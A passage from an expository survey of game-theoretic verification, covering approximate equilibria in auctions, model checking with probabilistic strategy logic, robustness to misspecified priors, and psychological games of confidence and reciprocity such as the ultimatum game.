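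The method simplifies the search but not the verification. The search starts from honest bids and repeatedly moves each bidder part of the way towards her best response. It optimises bids only at selected values and interpolates between them. Verification then compares the result with every bid a bidder could make, at every value she could have, even though the computer can examine only finitely many values.

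In the two-bidder auction, a finite number of checks can cover a continuum of values. Against a fixed strategy for Bob, a given bid wins with the same probability whatever Ann's value is, because the two bidders' values are independent. Her expected payoff from that bid is therefore a straight line in her value. Her best payoff is the upper edge of these lines, which curves upwards, so between two checked values it can't rise above the straight line joining the payoffs at those values. If a program computes the best payoff exactly at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, this proves that no type gains more than 0.00125 by deviating from bidding half its value. With a hundred intervals, the bound falls to 0.0000125.

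The bound that Bosshard and colleagues prove also requires independent values. If values are correlated, a second method estimates ε without a guarantee. Even the bound is weaker in practice than a machine-checked proof, because its expected payoffs are estimated by averaging over random samples. The researchers take very large samples but do not calculate confidence intervals, and they search for best responses heuristically.

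The method is useful because it can handle auctions nobody has solved by hand. Bosshard and colleagues tuned it on a standard auction with two items and three bidders, in 16 versions with known solutions. A plain implementation failed to converge to the target ε of 0.00001 even with 200,000 random samples, because a large error at a single value is enough to prevent convergence. The first version that always converged took 950 seconds on average, and later improvements cut this to under 5 seconds, not counting verification. Bosshard and colleagues then found accurate approximate equilibria for an auction with eight items and six bidders, much larger than earlier algorithms could handle.

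A small ε limits what a bidder can gain from deviating, but not how far her bid is from equilibrium. In the two-bidder auction, a bid that differs from v/2 by d lowers her expected payoff by 2d². An ε of 0.00001 therefore allows a bid to be off by about 0.002, roughly two hundred times ε. A seller who wants a guarantee about revenue or about who wins needs a separate bound.

### Model checking with a logic of strategies

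*Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no human to find the proof. The user supplies a finite model of the mechanism, with its states, actions, types and prior, and a formula in Probabilistic Strategy Logic for the property to check. Formulas in this logic can begin with "there is a strategy such that" or "for every strategy" and can compare probabilities.

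Since there are finitely many types and outcomes, a bidder's expected utility is a finite sum of probabilities multiplied by payoffs, which the logic can express. A formula in the logic can therefore express the inequalities that define a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and another can express the condition that no bidder expects to lose by taking part.

Mittelmann and colleagues distinguish properties by how much the bidders know. An ex ante property averages over everybody's types, an interim property takes one bidder's type as known and averages over the others' types, and an ex post property applies when all types are known. In the halving auction, honesty is optimal at the interim stage but not ex post, as the earlier example with Ann at 0.8 and Bob at 0.2 showed.

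One example is the "Buy-It-Now or Take-a-Chance" auction. The seller posts a high fixed price. A single bidder who accepts it gets the item, and if several accept, they compete in a second-price auction that starts from that price. If nobody accepts, all bidders submit bids and the seller picks a winner at random from the top few. The winner pays the highest bid outside that group, or a minimum price if that is higher. With bids of 9, 7 and 4, a minimum price of 2 and a draw between the top two, the two highest bidders have an even chance of winning, and the winner pays 4. Working through this mixture of rounds and chance by hand would be tedious, but a model checker treats it like any other set of states and transitions.

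Reducing a continuous auction to a finite model can change its equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob each value the item at 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability, they may bid only whole numbers, and a coin toss decides ties. Exhaustive checking confirms that bidding half is an equilibrium. Bidding half is no longer an equilibrium if the model also allows bids in quarters. A bidder with value 4 expects a profit of 1.67 from bidding 2, but 1.83 from bidding 1.25, just enough to beat a rival who bids 1. A model checker gives the right answer for both finite models, but neither answer establishes that bidding half is again an equilibrium when values are continuous.

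Verification can require an enormous amount of memory in the worst case. Mittelmann and colleagues rely on a result by Benjamin Aminof and others (2019) that checking a formula of this logic needs at most exponential space in the size of the model and triply exponential space in the size of the formula. For example, the triply exponential expression 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) equals 65,536 for n = 2 and has 78 digits for n = 3. Particular problems may need far less space, but *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) also concludes that the complexity of such logics hinders practical tools.

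The result covers only memoryless strategies, in which a player's choice depends only on the current state. If players can use the whole history, no algorithm can decide every case. The restriction doesn't matter for a single sealed bid. For an auction with several rounds, the modeller has to record in the state whatever the bidders should remember, which makes the model larger. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2024) extends the logic to measure how much one agent can learn by watching others, and proves the same triply exponential bound for memoryless strategies.

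Checking takes much less computation if the bidders' values are fixed and known to the modeller. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel, 2025) studies auctions in which sellers pay buyers to invite their friends. In one example, two sellers each start with a utility of 2 and a budget of 1, enough to pay a single buyer. If each pays a suitable buyer, their utilities rise to 3 and 4. This plan is not a Nash equilibrium, because the seller who gets 3 could instead pay a different buyer, attract the highest bidder to her own auction and get 4, which would leave the other seller with 1.

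A formula can test this by listing each seller's possible deviations. Checking the formula takes polynomial time if the auction's rules can also be computed in polynomial time. If formulas can also express what a group of sellers can achieve whatever the others do, checking them becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning that polynomial memory is enough but the time may grow exponentially. Deciding whether some sequence of payments reaches a goal that the sellers share is NP-complete. The model of Galimullin and colleagues has no types or prior, so these results do not carry over to Bayesian games.

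### Games played in stages

For games played in stages, such as the company's decision after testing its coding assistant, the solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what players believe after events that the strategies rule out, and for a long time algorithms had no general rule for setting those beliefs. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use a definition by the economist Giacomo Bonanno that adds a ranking of possible histories by plausibility. After an unexpected event, a player may give positive probability only to the most plausible histories that fit what she has seen.

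Konicki and colleagues' algorithm adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for games such as poker. It runs through the game many times, and at each decision point it gives more weight to actions that would have done better. It evaluates those actions using the player's current beliefs, which it updates after each run. It uses Bayes' rule for this at points the strategies can reach, and elsewhere spreads belief evenly over the most plausible histories.

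The method provably converges for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The computation it requires is polynomial in the size of the game tree, although the tree itself can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The guarantee improves slowly with more runs. If payoffs span 10 units and players have five actions, it takes up to 25 million runs to ensure that no one-step deviation gains more than 0.01.

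The method did much better than this in tests on about 2,000 games. The proof does not cover these games because the players' interests were not completely opposed. With payoffs of around ten, the largest gain from a one-step deviation averaged about 0.01 after 500 runs and slightly less after 5,000. Konicki and colleagues also give procedures for checking whether a proposed solution consists of best responses and satisfies Bayes' rule and the plausibility condition, so a user does not have to rely on convergence. When they used the algorithm to build simplified models of larger games, it helped in a card game with many hidden moves but showed no clear advantage in a bargaining game.

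The convergence proof would not apply to the coding assistant example, because the company's and the assistant's interests are not exactly opposed. The method also assumes that players remember everything they have observed, which rules out the version in which the assistant cannot tell whether it has already acted.

### When the prior is wrong

Every guarantee in this framework, including Bayesian incentive compatibility, depends on the prior. Harsanyi's construction gives all players the same prior. Bosshard and colleagues assume that the prior is common knowledge, and Mittelmann and colleagues assume that it is public. The proof by Barthe and colleagues holds for any prior, but the mechanism it covers must draw imaginary bidders from the correct prior.

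Suppose Ann and Bob bid half of their values because they believe that values are uniform. In fact, each represents two clients with uniform values and bids for whichever client values the item more. This makes high values more common, and the chance that Bob's value is below x is x² instead of x. If Ann's value is 0.6, bidding 0.3 wins 36% of the time and earns her 0.108 on average, while bidding 0.4 wins 64% of the time and earns 0.128. In equilibrium under the new prior, each bids two thirds of their value. The halving auction fails as well, because Ann now gains by exaggerating her value. The original proof is still valid, but only for bidders with uniform values.

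Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris addressed this objection in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005). They asked what a designer can achieve if she knows nothing about the bidders' beliefs and wants honesty to be an equilibrium whatever those beliefs are. If she wants a particular outcome for each combination of values, honesty has to be optimal ex post, meaning that no bidder would regret it after learning the others' types. This is because a bidder might be certain that Bob's value is 0.2, or that it is 0.3, and honesty must be best under every such belief. If each bidder's value depends only on her own type, honesty must then be a dominant strategy. If the designer would accept several outcomes for the same combination of values, honesty may not have to be optimal ex post, including in some problems where the payments must sum to zero.

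Robust mechanisms are also easier to verify, because the check involves no probabilities over types. Once Barthe and colleagues had annotated the program, their tool proved automatically that honest reporting is optimal under VCG, but proving the condition about the prior required a human. However, a designer who requires dominant strategies may have to give up a lot, like the seller who earned nothing from three willing bidders.

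A less demanding approach is to fix the bidding strategies and check them under several priors. Suppose both bidders bid half their values. Under the uniform prior, neither gains from deviating. Under the two-client prior, the largest gain is about 0.044, for a bidder with a value of about 0.82. A deviation's expected gain under a mixture of two beliefs is the weighted average of its gains under each, so the bound of 0.044 holds for every mixture of the two priors, even if Ann and Bob believe in different mixtures. Checking a few extreme priors can therefore cover a range of disagreement, but a bidder whose beliefs lie outside that range may gain more by deviating.

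## The confidence game and payoffs that depend on beliefs

A bidder's beliefs about her rivals affect what she bids, but winning the item is worth the same to her whatever she had expected. Many everyday payoffs are different. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she tips less than she thinks the driver expects. If she has w euros, tips m and thinks the driver expects μ, her utility is

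w − m − 2 · max(μ − m, 0).

Each euro she tips lowers her payoff by 1, and each euro by which the tip falls short of what she thinks the driver expects lowers it by another 2 through guilt. Suppose she has 20 euros and thinks the driver expects 3. A tip of 3 gives her a payoff of 17, while tips of 2 and 4 both give her 16. If she thought the driver expected 5, her best tip would be 5. Any tip she can afford is therefore an equilibrium if the driver expects it and she knows this.

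### Payoffs defined on beliefs

*Psychological games and sequential rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced a general theory of such games. Player i's payoff uᵢ(bᵢ, a) depends on everyone's actions, a, and on the player's own beliefs, bᵢ, which can be of any order. The passenger's payoff, for instance, depends on μ, which is a second-order belief because it is what she thinks the driver expects.

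*A Survey of Psychological Games* (Attanasi and Nagel, 2008) distinguishes this direct effect on payoffs from the usual role of beliefs in predicting what others will do. The passenger doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do, since her tip settles who gets what, but her belief still determines which tip is best.

The payoffs in a Bayesian game can also depend on beliefs, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that these beliefs are about facts, such as a bidder's value, and that the modeller supplies them along with the prior. In a psychological game, the payoffs depend on beliefs about what players will do. The modeller supplies only a formula for the payoffs, so nobody knows what they are in an equilibrium before finding that equilibrium.

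A psychological equilibrium consists of beliefs b and a strategy profile σ that meet two conditions:

1. b = β(σ).
2. uᵢ(bᵢ, σ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ.

Here σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and β(σ) denotes the beliefs that match σ, under which all players are certain that the others follow σ, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on. The inequality is the usual condition for a Nash equilibrium, except that bᵢ is the same on both sides, so a player who considers a deviation changes her strategy but not her beliefs.

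### Three players and a proposal

Geanakoplos and colleagues devised the confidence game, in which a proposer submits a proposal and chance sends it to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Whoever receives it accepts or rejects it. The proposer has no move, but his expectations affect the payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues set out the payoffs as follows, where b is the probability of acceptance that the proposer expects and c is player 2's estimate of b.

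| | If the recipient accepts | If the recipient rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 + 2b | −8b |
| Player 2, if she receives the proposal | 6c | 1 |
| Player 3, if she receives the proposal | 0 | 1 |

A confident proposer enjoys acceptance more and suffers much more from rejection. Player 2 is more willing to accept if she thinks the proposer is confident, and she prefers to accept when c is above 1/6. Player 3 always prefers to reject. If the proposal goes to one of them, the other gets 0.

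Since player 3 always rejects, the only unknown is the probability x that player 2 accepts. The proposal reaches her half the time, so the overall chance of acceptance is x/2. In equilibrium the proposer expects this, and player 2 knows he does, so b = c = x/2. Accepting is then worth 6 · x/2 = 3x to her, and rejecting is worth 1.

If x = 1, accepting gives her 3, so she accepts. If x = 0, accepting gives her 0, so she rejects. She will mix only if 3x = 1, which requires x = 1/3. There are no other equilibria.

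| Player 2 accepts with probability | Overall chance of acceptance | Proposer's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Player 3's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | −8/9 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The proposer wants acceptance, but his expected payoff is lowest in the equilibrium where acceptance is most likely. In that equilibrium, player 3 rejects any proposal that reaches her, so he succeeds only half the time. Because he correctly expects acceptance with probability 1/2, success is worth 2 to him and failure −4, for an average of −1. When player 2 always rejects, the proposer expects rejection and loses nothing.

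A proposer with correct expectations gets b(1 + 2b) − 8b(1 − b), which simplifies to 10b² − 7b. This is positive only if b is above 0.7, and player 3 makes that level of confidence impossible. If both recipients always accepted, the proposer would get 3.

In the mixed equilibrium, Player 2 accepts with probability 1/3, but she has no reason to prefer that probability to any other because both actions are worth 1 to her. If she thought the proposer even slightly more confident, she would always accept. Battigalli and Dufwenberg would interpret the 1/3 as the other players' uncertainty about what she will do, while Geanakoplos and colleagues also allow for actual randomisation.

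### Why beliefs stay fixed when a player deviates

Player 2 can't raise the value of accepting, 3x, by accepting more often, even though x is her own probability of accepting. That probability enters her payoff only because it equals what she thinks the proposer expects, and he formed his expectation before she chose. If she departs from her strategy, he doesn't know it in advance, and she knows that he doesn't.

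In one equilibrium, player 2 always rejects. The proposer expects rejection, so c = 0. If she receives the proposal and accepts it anyway, she gets 6 × 0 = 0 instead of 1. A test that let beliefs change with the deviation would put x = 1 into the formula, give her a payoff of 3, and wrongly discard this equilibrium. That calculation would be right if player 2 could publicly commit to accepting before the proposer formed his expectations, but then the game would have an additional move.

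Fixing the beliefs also turns the psychological game into an ordinary one. Once we put the beliefs that match a candidate profile into the payoff formulas, every payoff is a number, and we can test whether the profile is a Nash equilibrium in the usual way. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove a version of this equivalence for games with several stages.

Geanakoplos and colleagues proved that a finite psychological game has at least one equilibrium if its payoffs are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in beliefs changes payoffs by as little as one likes. Their proof, like Nash's, shows that some strategy profile is a best response to itself. For each profile, they assume that players' beliefs match it and find every player's best responses in the resulting ordinary game. Because payoffs are continuous, these responses cannot jump in a way that would leave no profile a best response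 to itself.

Suppose Bob can bring Ann flowers or nothing, and wants to surprise her. Bringing nothing is worth 0 to him, and bringing flowers is worth 1 − 2q, where q is the probability of flowers that he thinks she expects. He prefers to bring nothing if he thinks she is sure of getting flowers, and flowers if he thinks she is sure of getting nothing. The only equilibrium is q = 1/2, where he is indifferent.

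If a threshold replaces 1 − 2q, so that flowers are worth 1 when q is below 1/2 and −1 otherwise, the game has no equilibrium. Bob still has no pure equilibrium strategy, and he cannot mix because no value of q makes him indifferent. A modeller who introduces a penalty that starts abruptly at some level of expectation may therefore create a game with no equilibrium for a verifier to find.

### Why an ordinary payoff table cannot reproduce the game

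Fixed payoffs cannot reproduce the confidence game, in which the only equilibrium values of x are 0, 1/3 and 1. Player 3 rejects in every equilibrium, so player 2 compares just two payoffs, one for accepting and one for rejecting. If the payoff for accepting is higher, x must be 1, and if the payoff for rejecting is higher, x must be 0. If the two are equal, every x from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium.

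An ordinary payoff table can't represent the proposer's payoffs either. In such a table, his expected payoff would be linear in x. His actual payoff is 0 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1, so a table that matched both values would give −1/3 at x = 1/3, but he actually gets −8/9 there.

A modeller could write a correct table for any one equilibrium by putting that equilibrium's beliefs into the formulas. But accepting the proposal would be worth 0 to player 2 in one table, 1 in another and 3 in the last, so the modeller would have to know the equilibrium before writing the table.

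Geanakoplos and colleagues also give an example with a single active player, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg retell with slight changes. Bob can act boldly or timidly, and his payoff depends on what he thinks Ann expects. If he thinks she assigns probability q to his being bold, he gets 2 − q from boldness and 3(1 − q) from timidity. The equilibria are q = 0, q = 1/2 and q = 1, which give him 3, 1.5 and 1. Bob does best when Ann expects him to be timid, but if she expects him to be bold, he gets 1 from boldness and 0 from timidity. In an ordinary game, a single decision-maker could not have separate equilibria like these, because if two actions were equally good, every mixture of them would be an equilibrium too.

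### Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff

Kwiatkowska and colleagues built their solver into PRISM-games, a model checker for games that involve chance. A user writes payoffs as formulas in which the name of an action stands for its probability. In an ordinary game, the tool could compute every payoff before searching for equilibria. Here it has to keep the payoffs as formulas during the search, because they contain the probabilities it is solving for.

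The method finds an equilibrium with the highest total payoff in four steps:

1. Choose a support for each player.
2. Require that all the actions in a player's support have the same expected payoff, and that no action outside it has a higher one. The probabilities in each support must be positive and sum to 1.
3. Among the probabilities that satisfy these conditions, find those with the highest total payoff.
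4. Repeat for every combination of supports and keep the best result.

The tool states the equal-payoff condition by picking one action from each support and comparing the others with it. Steps 2 and 3 form a nonlinear program, an optimisation problem whose formulas can include terms other than constant multiples of the unknowns. Ordinary games with several players already involve some nonlinearity, because calculating an expected payoff requires multiplying the probabilities of different players' actions. In a psychological game, the payoffs being averaged also contain those probabilities. The tool passes each program to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

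In the confidence game, the proposer has no choice, and players 2 and 3 each have three possible supports: accept only, reject only, or both. Of the nine combinations, the six in which player 3 accepts with positive probability cannot be equilibria, because she would gain by rejecting. The other three lead to the equilibria in the table, with totals of 1, 1/9 and 1.

The search therefore ends in a tie between two equilibria with the same total payoff. The proposal succeeds half the time in one and never in the other. Kwiatkowska and colleagues break ties by having the optimiser maximise each player's individual payoff in turn, starting with player 1. Player 1 is the proposer and prefers 0 to −1, so the rule selects the equilibrium in which player 2 always rejects.

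### How the search grows

A player with k actions has 2ᵏ − 1 possible supports, because each action is either in or out and at least one must be in. The number of combinations is the product over all players,

∏(2^|Aᵢ| − 1),

where |Aᵢ| is the number of player i's actions. Three players with four actions each have 15 supports apiece, which makes 15³ = 3,375 combinations and as many nonlinear programs. With a fifth action each, the number rises to 31³ = 29,791. A fourth player with four actions would raise the original 3,375 to 50,625.

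Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggest running the programs in parallel and first removing supports that cannot yield an equilibrium. In the confidence game, noticing that player 3 never accepts would reduce the number of programs from nine to three. The size of this reduction depends on the game, and the number of supports still grows exponentially with the number of actions.

This count is the same for ordinary games, but each support can be harder to deal with when payoffs depend on beliefs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show this with a game in which only player 2 has a choice, between actions a and b. She gets 0 whatever she does. Player 1's payoff depends on p, the probability he gives to a. In equilibrium this is the probability with which she plays it, and his expected payoff is

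(40/9)p − (400/81)p².

Player 2 is always indifferent between the two actions, so every probability p of playing a is an equilibrium. The best equilibrium is p = 0.45, where the total payoff reaches its maximum of 1. Playing b for certain gives a total of 0, and playing a for certain gives about −0.49. Player 2 has to mix the actions to reach the maximum because player 1 prefers some uncertainty about which one player 2 will choose.

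In an ordinary game with one active player, the total would be a straight line in p, with its highest point at one end, so a solver would only need to check the two pure strategies. Here, checking only those two would give a best total of 0 and miss the equilibrium worth 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues stress that psychological payoffs may vary with the probabilities in almost any way. A curve with several peaks would be harder still, because a search that only moves uphill from its starting point may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

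### When expectations are wrong

Considering only equilibrium beliefs makes all these calculations much shorter. Strictly, player 2's second-order belief is a probability distribution over what the proposer might believe, and the proposer's belief is itself a distribution over strategies. In equilibrium, everyone is certain of everyone else's strategies and beliefs, so the number x describes the whole hierarchy. It also makes no difference there whether player 2's payoff depends on the proposer's actual confidence or on player 2's estimate of it.

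A limitation is that players in equilibrium cannot be wrong about each other's strategies. The proposer can still be unlucky. For example, he may assign acceptance a probability of 1/2 and fail half the time, which matches the odds he expected. But no equilibrium includes a proposer who expects player 2 to accept when her strategy is to reject.

The original payoffs do apply to him. If he expects acceptance with probability b and the actual probability is r, his average payoff is r(1 + 2b) − 8b(1 − r). Since player 3 never accepts, r is 1/2 if player 2 accepts and 0 if she rejects.

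| Proposer's expected chance of acceptance | Player 2 accepts | Player 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −1 | −4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The −1 and the 0 come from the two pure equilibria. The other two cells, where the proposer is surprised, contain his best and worst results. He would do best if player 2 thought he was confident and accepted, while he privately expected a refusal. If a modeller uses a single x for both the expected and the actual probability, the formulas cannot describe either surprise.

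Rational players can end up in those cells. Suppose all three are rational and believe the others are too, but may have different expectations. Everyone can work out that player 3 will reject. Player 2 may accept because she thinks the proposer is confident, or reject because she thinks he isn't, and he can't tell which she will do. The proposer's payoff may then be anywhere from −4 to 0.5, whereas in equilibrium it is always from −1 to 0.

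As Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe, the usual defence of equilibrium beliefs is that intelligent players can reproduce one another's reasoning and so reach the same correct conclusions. They doubt this is always plausible, since psychological games are often more complicated than ordinary ones and can have even more equilibria. In the confidence game, the proposer cannot work out by reasoning alone whether player 2 will accept. A shared history or a convention might help the proposer predict this, but two strangers have neither. Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore also analyse play without assuming equilibrium, and let payoffs depend on beliefs that change as a game unfolds, which the 1989 theory did not allow.

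## The ultimatum game, fairness and the order of moves

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, so a proposer who cared only about money would offer no more than that. But *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) reports that responders reject unfair offers even when they play only once, and that proposers tend to make fair ones.

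In the confidence game, the modeller specifies the psychological payoffs directly. Rabin instead derives them from the money at stake, with a rule that works for any two-player game with finitely many actions. The rule assumes that people will give up money to help someone who is being kind to them and to hurt someone who is being unkind.

### Kindness as a comparison

In Rabin's theory, the kindness of an action depends on what else the player could have done. To find how kind Ann is to Bob, take the action she expects from him and list the payoffs she could give him. His equitable payoff is halfway between the highest payoff on the list and the lowest, where the lowest ignores wasteful options (those that another option beats for one player without hurting the other). Ann's kindness is

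(Bob's payoff − his equitable payoff) / (his highest payoff − his lowest payoff),

where the lowest payoff in the denominator does include wasteful options. The result is always between −1 and 1/2. If nothing Ann can do changes Bob's payoff, her kindness is zero.

Ann's utility is her material payoff plus

k_B · (1 + k_A),

where k_A is her kindness to Bob and k_B is how kind she thinks he is being to her. If k_B is positive, she gains by being kind in return, and if it is negative, she gains by being unkind. Since k_B depends on what she thinks Bob expects her to do, it involves a second-order belief. A fairness equilibrium is a psychological equilibrium of the game with these utilities.

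Rabin applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 4X each if both cooperate and X each if both defect. A lone defector gets 6X and the other player gets 0. When both expect cooperation, each has a kindness of 1/2, because each gives the other 4X and could have given 0. Cooperating is then worth 4X + 3/4 and defecting 6X + 1/4, so mutual cooperation is a fairness equilibrium if X is at most 1/4. Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium for every X. Rabin argues that unconditional altruism could not produce both equilibria. Anyone willing to give up 2X so that a cooperator gains 4X would also cooperate with a defector, because that means giving up only X so that the defector gains 5X.

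### The reply to a greedy offer

Kwiatkowska and colleagues model a small ultimatum game in which the proposer has two options. A fair offer gives each player 5. A greedy offer gives him 9 and the responder 1 if she accepts, and nothing to either if she rejects. They simplify Rabin's utility to

material payoff + θ · (own kindness) · (other's kindness),

where θ is the player's sensitivity to reciprocity. They also measure kindness in the same units as the payoffs, without dividing by the range.

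Let r be the probability that the proposer assigns to the responder rejecting a greedy offer. A greedy offer then gives her 1 − r on average, and a fair one gives her 5. The midpoint is 3 − r/2, so the kindness of a fair offer is 2 + r/2 and that of a greedy offer is −(2 + r/2). After a greedy offer, accepting gives the proposer 9 and rejecting gives him 0. The midpoint is 4.5, so her kindness is 4.5 if she accepts and −4.5 if she rejects.

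Since the responder can't observe r, she has to use her own estimate of it. After a greedy offer, her utilities are

- accept: 1 − 4.5θ(2 + r/2)
- reject: 4.5θ(2 + r/2).

Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when 9θ(2 + r/2) ≤ 1. In equilibrium, r must equal the probability that she would reject. If she is certain to accept, r = 0 and the condition becomes θ ≤ 1/18. If she is certain to reject, r = 1, and rejecting is at least as good as accepting when θ ≥ 2/45. These thresholds follow from the payoffs in the model by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, who do not give them.

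Since 2/45 is about 0.044 and 1/18 is about 0.056, both replies are consistent with equilibrium beliefs for values of θ in between. For example, with θ = 0.05:

| What she thinks the proposer expected | Utility of accepting | Utility of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Rejection | 0.44 | 0.56 |

A greedy offer is more hostile if the proposer expected the responder to reject it, because he then expected to leave her with nothing. His expectation can therefore make her reject an offer she would otherwise accept. At this sensitivity, rejecting with probability 4/9 is also an equilibrium reply.

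### A promise the responder would not keep

Kwiatkowska and colleagues treated the two moves as simultaneous, so the responder chooses "accept" or "reject" without seeing the offer. Their solver requires each payoff to depend only on beliefs about actions in the current state, and a responder who reacted to an earlier offer would break that rule.

For players who do not care about reciprocity, the paper reports the equilibrium in which the proposer makes a greedy offer and the responder accepts, for a total payoff of 10. A fair offer combined with a threat to reject a greedy one is also an equilibrium with a total of 10, but the paper's tie-breaking rule favours the proposer. As the responder becomes more sensitive to reciprocity, the proposer becomes less likely to make a greedy offer. When θ = 1 for both players, the best equilibrium is a fair offer and acceptance, with a utility of 14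 each. The middle row of the table is calculated from the paper's formulas and does not appear in the paper.

| Sensitivity of both players | Best equilibrium with simultaneous moves | Proposer's utility | Responder's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Greedy, accept | 9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Greedy with probability 0.67, reject with probability 0.40 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Fair, accept | 14 | 14 |

The 14 consists of 5 in money and 4.5 × 2 = 9 for mutual kindness. But a responder with θ = 1 would reject a greedy offer. If she thought the proposer had expected her to accept, accepting would be worth −8 to her and rejecting 9. If she thought he had expected her to reject, the figures would be −10.25 and 11.25. Rejecting is better for her in both cases, so her promise to accept is not credible. The equilibrium check does not detect this because the proposer never makes the greedy offer.

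The promise also raises both players' utilities, because the model counts it as kindness even when the offer is fair. With simultaneous moves, the responder compares 14 for accepting with −4 for rejecting, although both replies to a fair offer leave each player with 5. In Rabin's theory her kindness would be zero here, since nothing she does changes the proposer's payoff. The proposer would then choose a greedy offer that he expected her to accept, which gives him 9, over a fair one, which gives him 5. So "fair, accept" is not a fairness equilibrium in Rabin's sense, whatever the stakes, but a fair offer combined with a threat to reject a greedy one is.

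Leaving out Rabin's "1 +" also lets players gain utility from mutual spite. At θ = 1, the simultaneous game has an equilibrium in which the proposer is greedy and the responder rejects. Neither gets any money, but each has a utility of 11.25 because the product of two negative kindnesses is positive. The total of 22.5 is below the 28 of the fair equilibrium but above the 10 that two selfish players get when they divide all the money. Under Rabin's formula, the utility of a player who is treated unkindly can't exceed their material payoff, so this gain is impossible. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a designer who ranks equilibria by total utility counts mutual spite as a good result.

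Kwiatkowska and colleagues also analyse a "reciprocity game", which differs only in that a responder who rejects after a greedy move takes 9 and leaves the proposer 1. At θ = 1 they again find "fair, accept", with a utility of 13 each. Battigalli's *Reciprocity* (2025) presents a game with the same payoffs as a choice between stopping at 5 each and letting the other player decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. Seen this way, the "greedy" move may be generous if the first player expects the other to take the 9.

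If the players move in order, the responder again breaks her promise. If she thinks the proposer expected her to accept, accepting is worth −7 to her and rejecting is worth 17. If she thinks he expected her to reject and take the 9, she wants to repay his generosity, so accepting is worth 9 and rejecting is worth 1. She can't be certain to give either reply in equilibrium, because each is best only if the proposer expected the other. At θ = 1 she rejects with probability 3/4, which makes both replies worth 5.

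### Judging kindness again after each move

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, found the same weakness in Rabin's theory, which Rabin had said needed extending to games played in stages. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If reciprocity matters enough, Rabin's theory allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates whatever the first player did. They found this implausible, because a reciprocal person has no reason to be kind to someone who has just defected.

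Requiring a best reply at every point of the game doesn't solve this, because the second player might still believe that the first is kind. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore also have the players update their beliefs. Once the first player has defected, the second treats the defection as certain and deliberate. She keeps her beliefs about later moves, then judges his kindness again using her updated beliefs. In a sequential reciprocity equilibrium, the players' initial beliefs are correct, and their choices at every point are best given their updated beliefs.

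In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player then always defects if the first player defects. If he cooperates, she cooperates when her sensitivity is above 1 and defects when it is below 0.5. Between those values, she cooperates with some probability. The first player may defect even if she would have returned his cooperation. If his own sensitivity is above 1, there is an equilibrium in which each expects the other to be unkind and is unkind in return.

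In the small ultimatum game, the theory gives the same thresholds, 1/18 and 2/45. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger treat rejection as wasteful, so accepting a greedy offer has a kindness of 0 and rejecting it has a kindness of −9, but the difference is still 9. At θ = 1, the responder rejects a greedy offer. A proposer who expects this makes the fair offer, which yields 5 rather than 0. The responder's reply then doesn't affect the payoffs, so neither player gains utility from reciprocity, and each has a utility of 5 instead of 14.

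The two methods predict the same offer, but a verifier who wants to know what happens after a mistake will get different answers from them. The responder would accept a greedy offer in the simultaneous model's best equilibrium, but would reject it when she moves second.

Some hostile equilibria remain under sequential reciprocity. If the proposer's sensitivity is at least 1/9, he may make a greedy offer even though he expects the responder to reject it. He regards her readiness to reject as unkind, and hurting her is worth more to him than the 5 he could have had.

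It also makes games harder to solve. How kind the first player's cooperation is depends on how he expects the second player to respond to it, and on how he expects she would have responded if he had defected. Backward induction fails because it solves each part of the game separately. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger consider every point of the game at once to prove that an equilibrium always exists in their model. They also show that dividing kindness by the range of payoffs, as Rabin does, can leave a game with no equilibrium, because a small change in beliefs can then change kindness abruptly.

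Without that division, the effect of reciprocity depends on the unit of money. In *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, an earlier version of their paper, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998) point out that if payoffs are in dollars, the reciprocity term is in dollars squared. They advise choosing θ only after fixing the unit. If every payoff in the small ultimatum game were ten times as large, the thresholds would fall to a tenth, and a responder with a fixed θ would be more likely to reject. Rabin expects the reverse in real life. He suggests that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority would take a million dollars out of ten million.

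The 1998 version also solves an ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer any whole number up to a total c. In every equilibrium it considers, the responder accepts all offers above

θc² / (2 + θc).

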